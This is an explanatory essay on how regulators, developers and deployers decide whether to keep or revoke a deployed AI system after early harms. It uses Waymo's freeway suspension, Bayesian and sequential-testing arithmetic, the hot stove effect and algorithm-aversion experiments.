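# Keeping or revoking a deployed AI system after early losses: how human overseers decide

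## What the decision is and who makes it

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a driverless taxi company, from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways after several entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too (Sataua, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, 2026), but its cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets.

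Organisations now give AI systems work that people or older software used to do, such as driving passengers, screening job applicants or answering customers. Nobody can test such a system in every situation it will meet, so some of its faults appear only in use. Someone with authority must then decide whether to keep the system, usually before anyone has enough experience with it to know how it would perform over years.

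### The terms

An *overseer* is a person or body with authority to take a deployed AI system out of use, as the DMV has over driverless cars on California's roads. A *revocation* is a decision that ends or narrows a deployed system's use. The DMV's order was a partial revocation because it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. The *fallback* is whatever does the task after a revocation, usually people or an older system. For a passenger who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway, it is probably a car with a human driver.

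An *early visible loss* is a harm or cost that the overseer knows of and attributes to the system before there has been enough use to estimate its long-run loss rate. For example, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment Corrections*, 2023). It can be difficult to attribute a harm to the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision, where a harm may come from the interaction of the model, its external tools and its settings, with no single point of failure. Whether a loss counts as early also depends on the kind of loss. A fleet of self-driving cars may have driven hundreds of millions of miles but met one rare hazard too seldom for anyone to estimate how often it handles that hazard badly.

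*Long-run performance* is the expected loss or gain per unit of use over the whole period the overseer would keep the system. For a robotaxi fleet, this could be injuries per million miles over all the years it would run. Short trials can give conflicting impressions of long-run performance because it depends on the setting as well as the system, and developers keep changing the system. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and it lost money. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*.

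### What does not count as revocation

A doctor who disregards a diagnostic program's advice about one patient has not revoked the program, which remains in use for the next patient. European law has separate rules for the two situations. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system (one for sensitive uses such as hiring or law enforcement) to design it so that the person watching can override an output or halt the system with a "stop" button. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend that use when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a comparison of legal powers to halt AI, calls the person at the button an "overseer". Under the definition above, that person is an overseer only if they also have the authority to keep the system off afterwards. Counting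 the users who ignore a system's advice therefore does not measure how often overseers revoke systems.

Cancelling a project before launch is also a different decision from revoking a deployed system. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) use *non-development* for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and *abandonment* for a decision to stop building or using one. Only abandonment after launch is revocation. Before launch, the system has no record of ordinary use and no customers who depend on it, and organisations often stop for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as too small a dataset or a lack of money or expertise. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act provides a workable definition of launch. It defines "putting into service" as the supply of a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the maker's own use. A temporary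 real-world trial under the Act's conditions does not count.

When a developer pauses training, it stops work on a model still in development, while the models it has already released keep running. Customers don't lose a service, so no fallback is needed. A single incident may lead a developer to pause training, withdraw a released model, or both.

### From narrowed use to permanent shutdown

The mildest revocation narrows a system's use. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a developer can block certain users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter outputs, or forbid high-stakes applications. These limits are mostly settings and contract terms, and the developer can lift them about as quickly as it imposed them. It can also exempt the customers with the most to lose. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, the developer restores an hourly cap for everyone except emergency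 services and similar users, then removes it some months later.

Suspension temporarily stops all use of a system, or all use of one kind. Switching the system back on may take minutes, but someone has to approve it first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action, which the DMV will review, before returning to freeways in the state. Outside California, Waymo paused voluntarily and can decide for itself when to resume.

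A rollback returns users to an older version. It works only if the older version still exists and does not share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues provide for withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether they share it. Customers may also rely on features the newer version added. If the older model can take in less text at once, for example, their longer requests will fail. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the harder problem that there may be no safe state to return to after an AI agent has taken irreversible actions. For example, restoring an older version does not recall a payment the newer one has sent. The developer can easily undo the rollback itself as long as it keeps the newer version.

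Replacing a system means giving its task to a different system or back to people. The old system may still be intact, but by then the organisation has signed contracts, trained staff and moved its data, so switching back could cost as much as the first switch.

Some forms of permanent shutdown are much more final than others. A developer can bring back a model that it took off the market and stored. If it has destroyed the model and the associated data, the most drastic option O'Brien and colleagues list, it would have to train a new one. A regulator can go beyond restricting a company's permission and take it away. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

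The easier an action is to reverse, the less evidence an overseer should need before taking it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. This seems right, because an overseer who restricts a system's use by mistake can soon lift the restriction.

### Who can order it

The overseer is usually the developer, the organisation that uses the system, a regulator or a court. In the AI Act, the developer is the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One company can be both, as Waymo is.

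A developer that runs its model on servers it controls and lets customers use it over the internet can order any of the five forms for all customers at once. Some have published their procedures. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, Anthropic's usage policy sets out steps from throttling a customer's access to suspending and then terminating it, and OpenAI gives customers advance notice before it retires a model. A developer that has released the model itself for anyone to download cannot impose any of the five forms this way, because the copies run on other people's machines.

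Developers know most about how a model works and what tests have found, and they can watch it across many customers. They know less about what happens after an answer leaves their servers. Their commercial incentives mostly favour keeping the model. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons a developer might hesitate to withdraw one, including lost income, customers leaving for a competitor, legal claims where the contract does not allow withdrawal, and possible gains for less cautious rivals. They expected developers to become more reluctant as more products came to depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica within three days because it made things up, before many products could have come to depend on either.

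The deployer can narrow, suspend, replace or end its own use of the system, but not anyone else's, and it can roll back only if an older version is still available. It sees the system in its actual setting, and it often knows the fallback best because its own staff used to do the work. It collects the savings from automation and bears the disruption of going back, while some of the system's errors may affect job applicants, patients or other road users. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act requires rather little of deployers beyond monitoring and suspension. Even those duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

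Regulators can restrict or suspend a system's use, or remove it from the market. They seldom order a particular rollback or replacement, but they can cause one by banning the current version until the company fixes it. Under the EU's AI Act, a *withdrawal* prevents further supply of a system, whereas a *recall* returns, disables or takes out of service a system that deployers already have. National market surveillance authorities generally enforce the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those on general-purpose models. Powers elsewhere vary widely. *The Law of Stop* reports that China's rules on generative AI include a power to order a service suspended, while Utah's AI statute and the chatbot statutes of twelve American states have no provision for halting a system.

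A regulator learns of trouble from mandatory reports, outside complaints and its own investigations. It hears about accidents that happened but not about those the system prevented, since these generate no reports. The regulator has no share in the system's profits, and it can expect blame for a harm it foresaw and allowed.

A court acts only when someone brings a case. It can then issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, ranging from a narrow limit to a complete stop. One American state statute in *The Law of Stop* provides for injunctions against further violations and, after a finding of violation, for suspending or revoking the offender's licence on the attorney general's recommendation. Judges have no commercial interest in the result, but they depend on the evidence that the parties present. They usually decide whether someone broke the law, which doesn't settle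 whether the system performs better than its fallback.

### The two mistakes

An overseer who must keep or revoke a system can go wrong in two ways.

| | The system would do better than its fallback | The system would do worse than its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer keeps the system** | Correct retention | Wrongful retention: people bear losses that the fallback would have avoided |
| **Overseer revokes the system** | Wrongful revocation: people bear losses that the system would have avoided | Correct revocation |

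"Wrongful" describes the result, not the overseer's conduct. An agency may act sensibly on the evidence it has and still remove the better system.

Placing a case in the right column of the table requires comparing the system with its fallback, so the system's own record is not enough. Let *s* be the expected loss per use with the system and *f* the expected loss per use with the fallback, each net of any benefits. Revocation is wrongful when *s* is smaller than *f*, and retention is wrongful when *s* is larger. Over *n* further uses, the mistake adds *n* times the difference to the expected loss. Suppose that a program wrongly rejects 30 of every 1,000 claims for a public benefit. If caseworkers would wrongly reject 50, revoking the program over the next 100,000 claims means 2,000 additional wrongful rejections. If caseworkers would wrongly reject 10, keeping the program means 2,000 additional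 wrongful rejections, even though the program's errors and the news coverage of them are the same in both cases.

Switching to the fallback is itself disruptive, and that disruption counts against the fallback. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. A system slightly worse than its fallback may therefore not be worth removing if it has only a short time left to run.

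The comparison must also cover the specific use the overseer is withdrawing. Waymo publishes crash figures that compare its cars favourably with human drivers, but they cover all its driverless miles, and the DMV's concern was freeway construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so cars that differ from today's may have driven many of those miles. Data on the fallback are often poorer still. An organisation may never have counted the errors its staff made before it introduced the system, and for some new services the fallback is that nobody does the task.

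Overseers who wrongly keep a system tend to find out, because the losses continue and people keep reporting them. If they wrongly revoke it, the system stops producing the record that could prove them wrong, unless some use continues under closer supervision. Waymo, for example, is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

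## What early losses show about long-run performance

Suppose a city agency hands a task from its caseworkers to an AI system. The caseworkers caused an average of one serious loss a month. A good AI would average 0.5 a month, and a bad one would average 2. Before launch, the agency thought there was an 80% chance that the AI was good. The AI causes one serious loss in its first month, and the agency must decide whether to go back to the caseworkers.

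### How much one loss should count

Even a good AI has unlucky months. If losses happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives how often to expect such months. If the average is *m* losses a month, the probability of exactly *k* losses in a month is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where e is about 2.718.

| Losses in one month | Good AI (average 0.5) | Caseworkers (average 1) | Bad AI (average 2) |
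|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| One | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% | 59% |

A month with one loss is about as likely with a good AI as with a bad one, so it barely helps the agency tell them apart. The agency can calculate how much the loss should change its confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. Of 1,000 agencies in the same position, about 800 would have a good AI, and 243 of those would see exactly one loss in the first month. Of the 200 with a bad AI, 54 would. So 243 of the 297 agencies that see one loss, or 82%, have a good AI. The agency should be slightly more confident in its AI after the loss, because a bad AI would probably have done worse. The AI's expected rate is now 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 2 = 0.77 losses a month, which is below the caseworkers' rate of 1, so the agency should keep it.

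About 61 of the good AIs and 54 of the bad ones would have two losses in the first month. An AI with two losses therefore has a 53% chance of being good and an expected loss rate of 1.21. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance that the AI is good, so the agency should revoke if it can learn nothing more by waiting.

Timing also matters, because an overseer who has to respond within days of a loss decides when the evidence looks worst. An 80% chance that the AI is good is odds of 4 to 1. Each loss divides the odds by 4, since a bad AI causes losses four times as often, and each month of use multiplies them by about 4.5. If the single loss happens on the second day, an agency that decides that evening has odds of about 1.1 to 1 and an expected loss rate of 1.21, so it revokes. If it waits and nothing else goes wrong, the expected rate is back below 1 by day 14, and by the end of the month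 the agency is 82% confident that the AI is good.

The same evidence can support either choice, depending on an agency's initial estimate. An agency that began with a 50% chance that the AI was good would be at 35% after one loss, the same as the first agency after two, and should revoke the system. An agency that began at 90% would still be at 72% after two losses and should keep it. All three agencies have reasoned correctly. They disagree about what they knew before launch, from pre-launch tests or the record of similar systems elsewhere, so arguing further about the loss won't settle the disagreement.

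A real system's loss rate can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and a common way to estimate it treats prior belief as if it were earlier experience. An agency whose prior is worth 4 losses in 5 months starts with an expected rate of 0.8 losses a month. Two losses in the first real month make it 6 losses in 6 months, or a rate of 1, the same as the caseworkers' rate. If the prior were worth 40 losses in 50 months, the same two losses would raise the estimate only to 0.82. It is useful for an overseer to record before launch how many months the prior is worth, because that number is hard to choose honestly after a bad week.

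### What happens when the overseer keeps checking

Now suppose that the agency reviews the AI every month and revokes it after any month with at least two losses, or at least twice the caseworkers' average. A good AI has only a 9% chance of such a month, but its chance of getting through a whole year without one is 0.91¹², or about 32%. The rule therefore has a 68% chance of removing the good AI within a year. It would have a 97% chance of removing the caseworkers if applied to them.

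The agency could instead wait until the end of the year and revoke the AI only if total losses have reached 12, the number it would expect from the caseworkers. This rule removes the good AI with probability 2%, but it leaves a bad AI running all year, causing about 24 losses where the caseworkers would have caused 12. If the agency instead revokes as soon as the count reaches 12, a bad AI runs for only six months on average. The risk to the good AI is still 2%, because a count that reaches 12 in August is still at least 12 in December.

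The agency could decide in less than six months by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. After each new observation, the tester compares how likely the whole record is under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio passes a limit set in advance. If the agency accepts about a 5% chance of each mistake, it revokes the AI once the record is 19 times as likely with a bad AI as with a good one, and ends the special monitoring once the record is 19 times as likely with a good one. Three losses lead to revocation only if they come within the first 24 days, and four only if they come within about seven weeks. An AI with no losses passes after two months. On average, the test removes a bad AI in two to three months and clears a good one in three to four. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved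 that no other test with the same error rates needs less data on average.

Wald's test assumes continuous monitoring, but many overseers meet on fixed dates. Statisticians devised group-sequential boundaries for such overseers, and boards that monitor clinical trials also use them. The designer chooses the total risk of a false alarm to accept and divides it among the planned reviews. For example, the agency could meet every quarter and revoke if the running total has reached 5 in March, 8 in June, 10 in September or 12 in December.

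| Rule | Chance of removing the good AI within a year | Chance of removing the bad AI within three months | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more losses in any month | 68% | 93% | over 99% |
| Total of 12, counted at the end of the year | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Total of 12, acting as soon as the count reaches it | 2% | 2% | 54% |
| Quarterly totals of 5, 8, 10 and 12 | 4% | 71% | 92% |

The quarterly plan takes somewhat longer to revoke a bad AI, but it nearly eliminates the risk of revoking a good one. Its early thresholds are high relative to the time elapsed, whereas the monthly rule sets them too low.

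Vaccine regulators have faced this problem for years, since they too check the data on a new product repeatedly for rare harms. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the founders of the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring network, chose Wald's kind of test because they planned to check the data weekly. Later monitors often use a variant called MaxSPRT, which does not require them to guess in advance how harmful a bad product would be. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that they set the threshold before monitoring starts, based on the false-alarm risk they will accept, the number of planned looks and the data they expect at each look. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests of this kind against the background rate of each illness.

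MaxSPRT has done fairly well on cases with known answers. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test by Brown and colleagues on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm about two harmless ones.

Interpreting early losses still requires a sound baseline. The Datalink's team tested their system on an older whooping-cough vaccine, expecting it to look worse than its replacement, but it looked better. Recorded seizures had risen over the years, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. An AI system could likewise look worse than caseworkers if its operator logs every error it makes but nobody logged theirs. First reports can also be wrong. *Robust Alpha Spending for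 Unstable Data* explains how to correct the thresholds when some of the events already counted turn out not to have happened.

### Harms too rare to count

The agency can learn a lot in a few months because its losses are frequent, but road deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), by two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. The benchmark was the human record for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

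| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

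The first row follows from the Poisson formula. If the average is 3 events, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%. A fleet must therefore drive the distance over which human drivers would cause about three deaths, and cause none itself. Similarly, the city agency would need three months without a loss to conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that its AI was no worse than the caseworkers. The second row is much larger because a precise estimate requires the fleet to have caused about 96 deaths.

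Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, they would need to cover 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic because they had assumed a known, fixed human death rate, when the rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before launch, and recommended other kinds of testing and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

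Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. In February 2023, Waymo reported on its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). Its total reached 220.6 million miles by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June. The June total exceeds the 161 million miles listed in the table for injuries, and Waymo reports a large and statistically significant reduction in injuries. For deaths, the total is just short of the 275 million miles that even a fleet with no deaths would need. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. At the 4 million miles a week it reported around the time it passed 170 million, driving 11 billion miles would take roughly 50 years.

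So the same fleet may give an overseer good evidence about common harms and almost none about the worst ones. What the overseer does then depends on who has the burden of proof. *Driving to Safety* examines whether the data can rule out that the cars are no better than people. Vaccine monitors assume there is no excess risk and look for evidence against that. With too little data, neither test is conclusive, and the overseer falls back on their default. I think this explains many disputes in which both sides say the data support them.

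### What a software update does to the record

These calculations of miles and months apply only if the system stays the same. A developer can replace every copy of an AI system overnight, much faster than caseworkers change.

Suppose the agency's AI has had two losses in four months, and the agency's confidence that the system is good has risen from 80% to 99%. Then the developer installs a major update, which the agency thinks has a 20% chance of turning a good system into a bad one. Its confidence falls to about 79%, roughly where it was before launch. If there are two losses in the next month, an agency that ignores the update will still be 97% sure that the system is good and will keep it, while one that accounts for the update will be only about 52% sure and will expect a loss rate above the caseworkers'.

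Updates also weaken old evidence against a system. A loss is weaker evidence about the current version if the developer has found and fixed the cause, though the fix has no track record yet and may have introduced a new fault.

Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It notes that studies of automatic emergency braking pool data even across manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to judge the service's effect on safety so far. Recent miles also count heavily, since the fleet drove 50.7 million of its 271.3 million miles between April and June 2026. But a pooled record cannot show that a new release is safe. Waymo relies on tests before each launch for that, and an overseer has to judge those tests separately.

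A sensible overseer would therefore ask what changed, and discount the old record more after a new model than after a corrected street map. A system that changes every few weeks is harder to judge, because each version may be replaced before it has been used enough to measure how often rare events happen.

### Continuing in order to learn

After two losses in the first month, the agency's expected rate was 1.21. Revocation looked right at that rate in a calculation that omitted the value of another month's evidence.

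Suppose 11 months remain in the year. If the agency goes back to the caseworkers at once, it expects 11 losses. It could instead keep the AI for one more month and then choose for the remaining ten. In that month, it expects about 0.21 more losses than with the caseworkers. If the month passes without a loss (a 38% chance), the agency is 83% confident in the AI, keeps it, and expects 0.75 losses a month from then on. Otherwise, it goes back to the caseworkers. With this plan, it expects 10.2 losses over the 11 months instead of 11. The trial is worthwhile whenever more than about two months of use would follow it.

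Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler must choose between a machine with known odds and one whose odds they can discover only by playing. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, analysed a version that closely fits an overseer's situation. A user chooses between a technology with a known cost and a new one that breaks down at random, at a rate the user knows only to be either high or low. Each breakdown makes the user abruptly more pessimistic, and each day without one makes them slightly more optimistic. The best policy is to keep the new technology until the probability that its breakdown rate is high passes a cutoff, which is higher than the cutoff for a user who considers only immediate costs.

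Suppose a good AI never causes a loss, a bad one causes 2 a month, and the agency expects to need the system for about ten more months. By Keller and Rady's formula, the agency should keep using the AI until it is 95% sure that the AI is bad. If it considered only the next month's losses, it would stop at 50%. The thresholds differ because a good AI would save ten losses over the whole period, while a bad one would be identified by its first loss after about two weeks, when it would have caused half a loss more than the caseworkers.

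Others can learn from the trial too. Keller and Rady assume that the machines are either all good or all bad, so everyone can learn from each user's breakdowns. Their example is Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. The more users share results, the more a trial is worth to them jointly, although each would prefer that someone else ran it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* applies similar reasoning to driverless cars, which would cover more miles and improve faster if more people used them.

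The argument holds only if someone counts the losses properly and the overseer is willing to revoke the AI should the next month go badly. An agency that keeps the AI whatever happens gains nothing from the evidence. The calculation also treats every loss as equal, whoever suffers it, so people who bear the risk of the trial might reasonably object to it.

### The hot stove effect

An overseer who revokes an AI early gives up the later evidence that could show the decision was wrong. Under the rule of revoking after two losses in any month, about 38% of the AIs removed after the first month would be good ones. These good AIs would have records averaging 2.2 losses a month, more than four times their true rate. Nobody would correct those records, whereas further losses would soon expose a bad AI that the agency had kept.

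Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that, after jumping on a hot stove, would never jump even on a cold one, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March argued that people and organisations can seem averse to risk or novelty simply because they repeat what has worked and avoid what has not. Adapting more slowly reduces this bias, which is strongest against new and variable options because they are the most likely to look worse at first than they are.

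Early losses can bias an estimate even when people only cut back on an option rather than avoid it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered someone who tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true average is zero and its results have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the person ends up with an estimate of −0.14, and 59% of people end up with a negative estimate. After a bad start, the early results still make up most of the evidence because only one new result is added. Restricting an AI system to a small part of its former work therefore keeps some evidence coming in but doesn't remove the bias.

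Denrell proves that people who update by Bayes' rule are correct on average, but that most of them still underestimate the option. A minority with long and favourable experience balances them out. An overseer can therefore follow every step above correctly and still be more likely to undervalue the system than to overvalue it.

Laboratory studies have found the hot stove effect in individual choices, and *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's summary of the research, describes managers who borrowed and invested less after bad experiences. These people were choosing for themselves or their firms, so how strongly the effect influences overseers of AI systems is an open question. An overseer can weaken it by continuing to test a revoked system where it can do no harm, or by setting a date to reconsider the decision.

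### When one loss is enough

Everything so far has treated losses as interchangeable events to count. Sometimes what happened matters more than how many times it happened.

A loss may reveal a kind of failure the overseer did not know about. Suppose the agency's AI sends one person's medical file to another. Engineers judge that only 1 in 100 of a good AI's losses would be of this kind, compared with half of a bad AI's. If this is the only loss in the first month, the chance that the AI is good drops from 80% to 8%. If the overseer knew only that one loss had occurred, and not what kind, the chance would have risen to 82%. Keller and Rady show that if a good system could never fail in this way, a single breakdown proves the system is bad and the user should switch at once. If nobody can explain the failure, the overseer has no sound basis for the old estimate, and suspending the AI while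 engineers investigate is usually worthwhile.

A fault shared by every copy of an AI system is also more serious than its first occurrence suggests. If one caseworker misreads a rule, a colleague may still read it correctly, but every copy of the system is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. The losses are therefore not independent, and the Poisson calculation underestimates how many may occur together. The Waymo cars that drove into a closed construction zone seem to be an example. Their mistake is weak evidence about the fleet's general safety but strong evidence about how it handles such zones. An overseer who can identify the situations that trigger the fault can withdraw the system from them.

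In the last case, the harm is catastrophic or irreversible, and the value of learning can disappear. The agency's extra month had a net benefit of about 0.76 losses. Suppose the second loss had revealed a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a disaster that the caseworkers could not cause and that would be as bad as 1,000 ordinary losses. This risk adds one expected loss to the trial month alone, so the trial is no longer worth running. The overseer also cannot wait to measure such a risk, because a reliable estimate would require several disasters.

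Severity alone doesn't justify revocation, because whatever replaces the system may cause the same harm. At the average American death rate in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. One death in that distance would be no evidence that the cars were worse than human drivers. It would still be a reason to find out how the death happened, and to stop the cars at once if the same failure could happen across the fleet.

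## How people react when they see an AI system err

An overseer who followed the calculations above would usually treat a single ordinary loss as weak evidence. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people actually respond when they see a machine make mistakes. In a typical experiment, participants see forecasts by a statistical model and then decide whether to rely on the model or on a person.

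Much of this research concerns *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). By "algorithm" they meant any formula or mechanical rule that makes forecasts from evidence, and the models in their experiments were much simpler than a chatbot or a driverless car. Psychologists had known since the 1950s that such formulas usually predict better than experts. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000 and put the average advantage at 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people so often chose the human anyway.

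### The original experiments

In their first study, 361 people at a laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They used facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. They also learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to predict this from the same facts.

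The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model make predictions for 15 students and saw the true result after each. Another made its own 15 predictions and saw the true results, and a third did both. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to predict the results of ten more students, and earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for all ten.

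The counts below come from *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the study's results from the original data. The confidence ratings are averages on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own predictions | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
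| The model's predictions | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Nearly two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it did. Seeing people's own mistakes made almost no difference to their choice. Ninety people saw both the model's predictions and their own, so they could compare the model directly with its fallback, their own judgement. Of these, 61 saw the model do better than they did over the 15 students, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

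The model predicted better than the participants, but not very well. In the first stage it missed by about 23 percentiles on average, and they missed by about 27. People watching 15 predictions, nearly all of them far off, could easily overlook a difference that small. That might explain indifference between the model and themselves, but participants who had seen both preferred themselves by more than three to one. Choosing themselves also cost them little, since they would have earned $1.38 on average with their own predictions and $1.78 with the model's.

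Dietvorst and colleagues then varied the set-up in four more studies. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of predictions, and the researchers tested three ways of paying for accuracy. The aversion persisted under all three. It was strongest when a prediction only had to be within 20 percentiles of the truth, apparently because the easier target made people more confident in themselves.

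Studies 3a and 3b tested whether people would stay with a model that was much better than they were. Online participants, 410 in Study 3a and 1,036 in Study 3b, ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by a little over 4 places on average and the participants by more than 8. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was much smaller than in Study 1. Among people who saw the model beat them, the effect was statistically significant only in the larger Study 3b.

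In Study 4, 354 people each saw exactly what one participant in Study 1 had seen, and chose between the model's predictions and that participant's. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the aversion. Still, people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be greatest among those whose forecasts the algorithm would replace. If so, caseworkers may be especially averse to a system that took over their work, which matters when an agency head asks them whether to keep it.

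The model outperformed the people in all five studies, so abandoning it was always a mistake. The experiments show that people abandon good algorithms after seeing them err, but they cannot show whether people would abandon bad ones even faster.

### Why people turn away

One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Their expectations were certainly unrealistic. Participants in Study 3b who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17. The real figures were 6 and 2. It was therefore reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model when they saw it get far fewer right than they expected.

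Disappointment that the model was not perfect does not explain people's choices well. In every group, people still believed that the model was more likely than a human to get a state exactly right. Even among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people learn more from a model's small mistakes than from a human's larger ones. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

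Confidence does not fully explain people's choices either. In Study 1, people who had seen the model were about as confident in it as in themselves, yet most of them chose themselves. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm as such. Better data can correct an overseer's false belief about how often a system errs, but it may do little to change the decision of an overseer who simply prefers that a person do the job.

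Another explanation is that people expect a human to learn from a mistake but an algorithm to repeat it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested this in seven preregistered studies. They first asked 200 people to rate how well humans and algorithms can learn, on a scale from 1 to 7. For recommending medical treatment, people gave humans 5.8 and algorithms 4.6. In the next study, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had evaluated personality traits correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more and thought the psychologist was much more capable of learning from mistakes. A statistical analysis linked the difference in trust to that belief.

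Evidence of learning reduced the aversion, as it should if the explanation is right. Some participants read that the algorithm had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% over its first year. They trusted it as much as they trusted a psychologist. In another study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a chance of a $1 bonus if they picked the more accurate one. Of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27% chose it, compared with 51% of those who read that it was right 80% of the time and 66% of those who read that it had improved to 80%.

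This response was partly sensible, because an algorithm that was right 70% of the time over the first six months and 80% over the year must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half, if it did a similar amount of work throughout. The more surprising result is that disclosing a 20% error rate nearly doubled the algorithm's share. Information about errors can evidently help an algorithm when people had expected worse, or when they read a summary instead of watching it fail.

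The label alone also had a large effect. When Reich and colleagues offered people an "algorithm" to judge the quality of an artwork, 44% chose it over their own judgement, compared with 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The label could mislead an overseer, because a system built by machine learning does not necessarily learn from its errors in use. Whether it repeats a particular mistake depends on how the developer responds.

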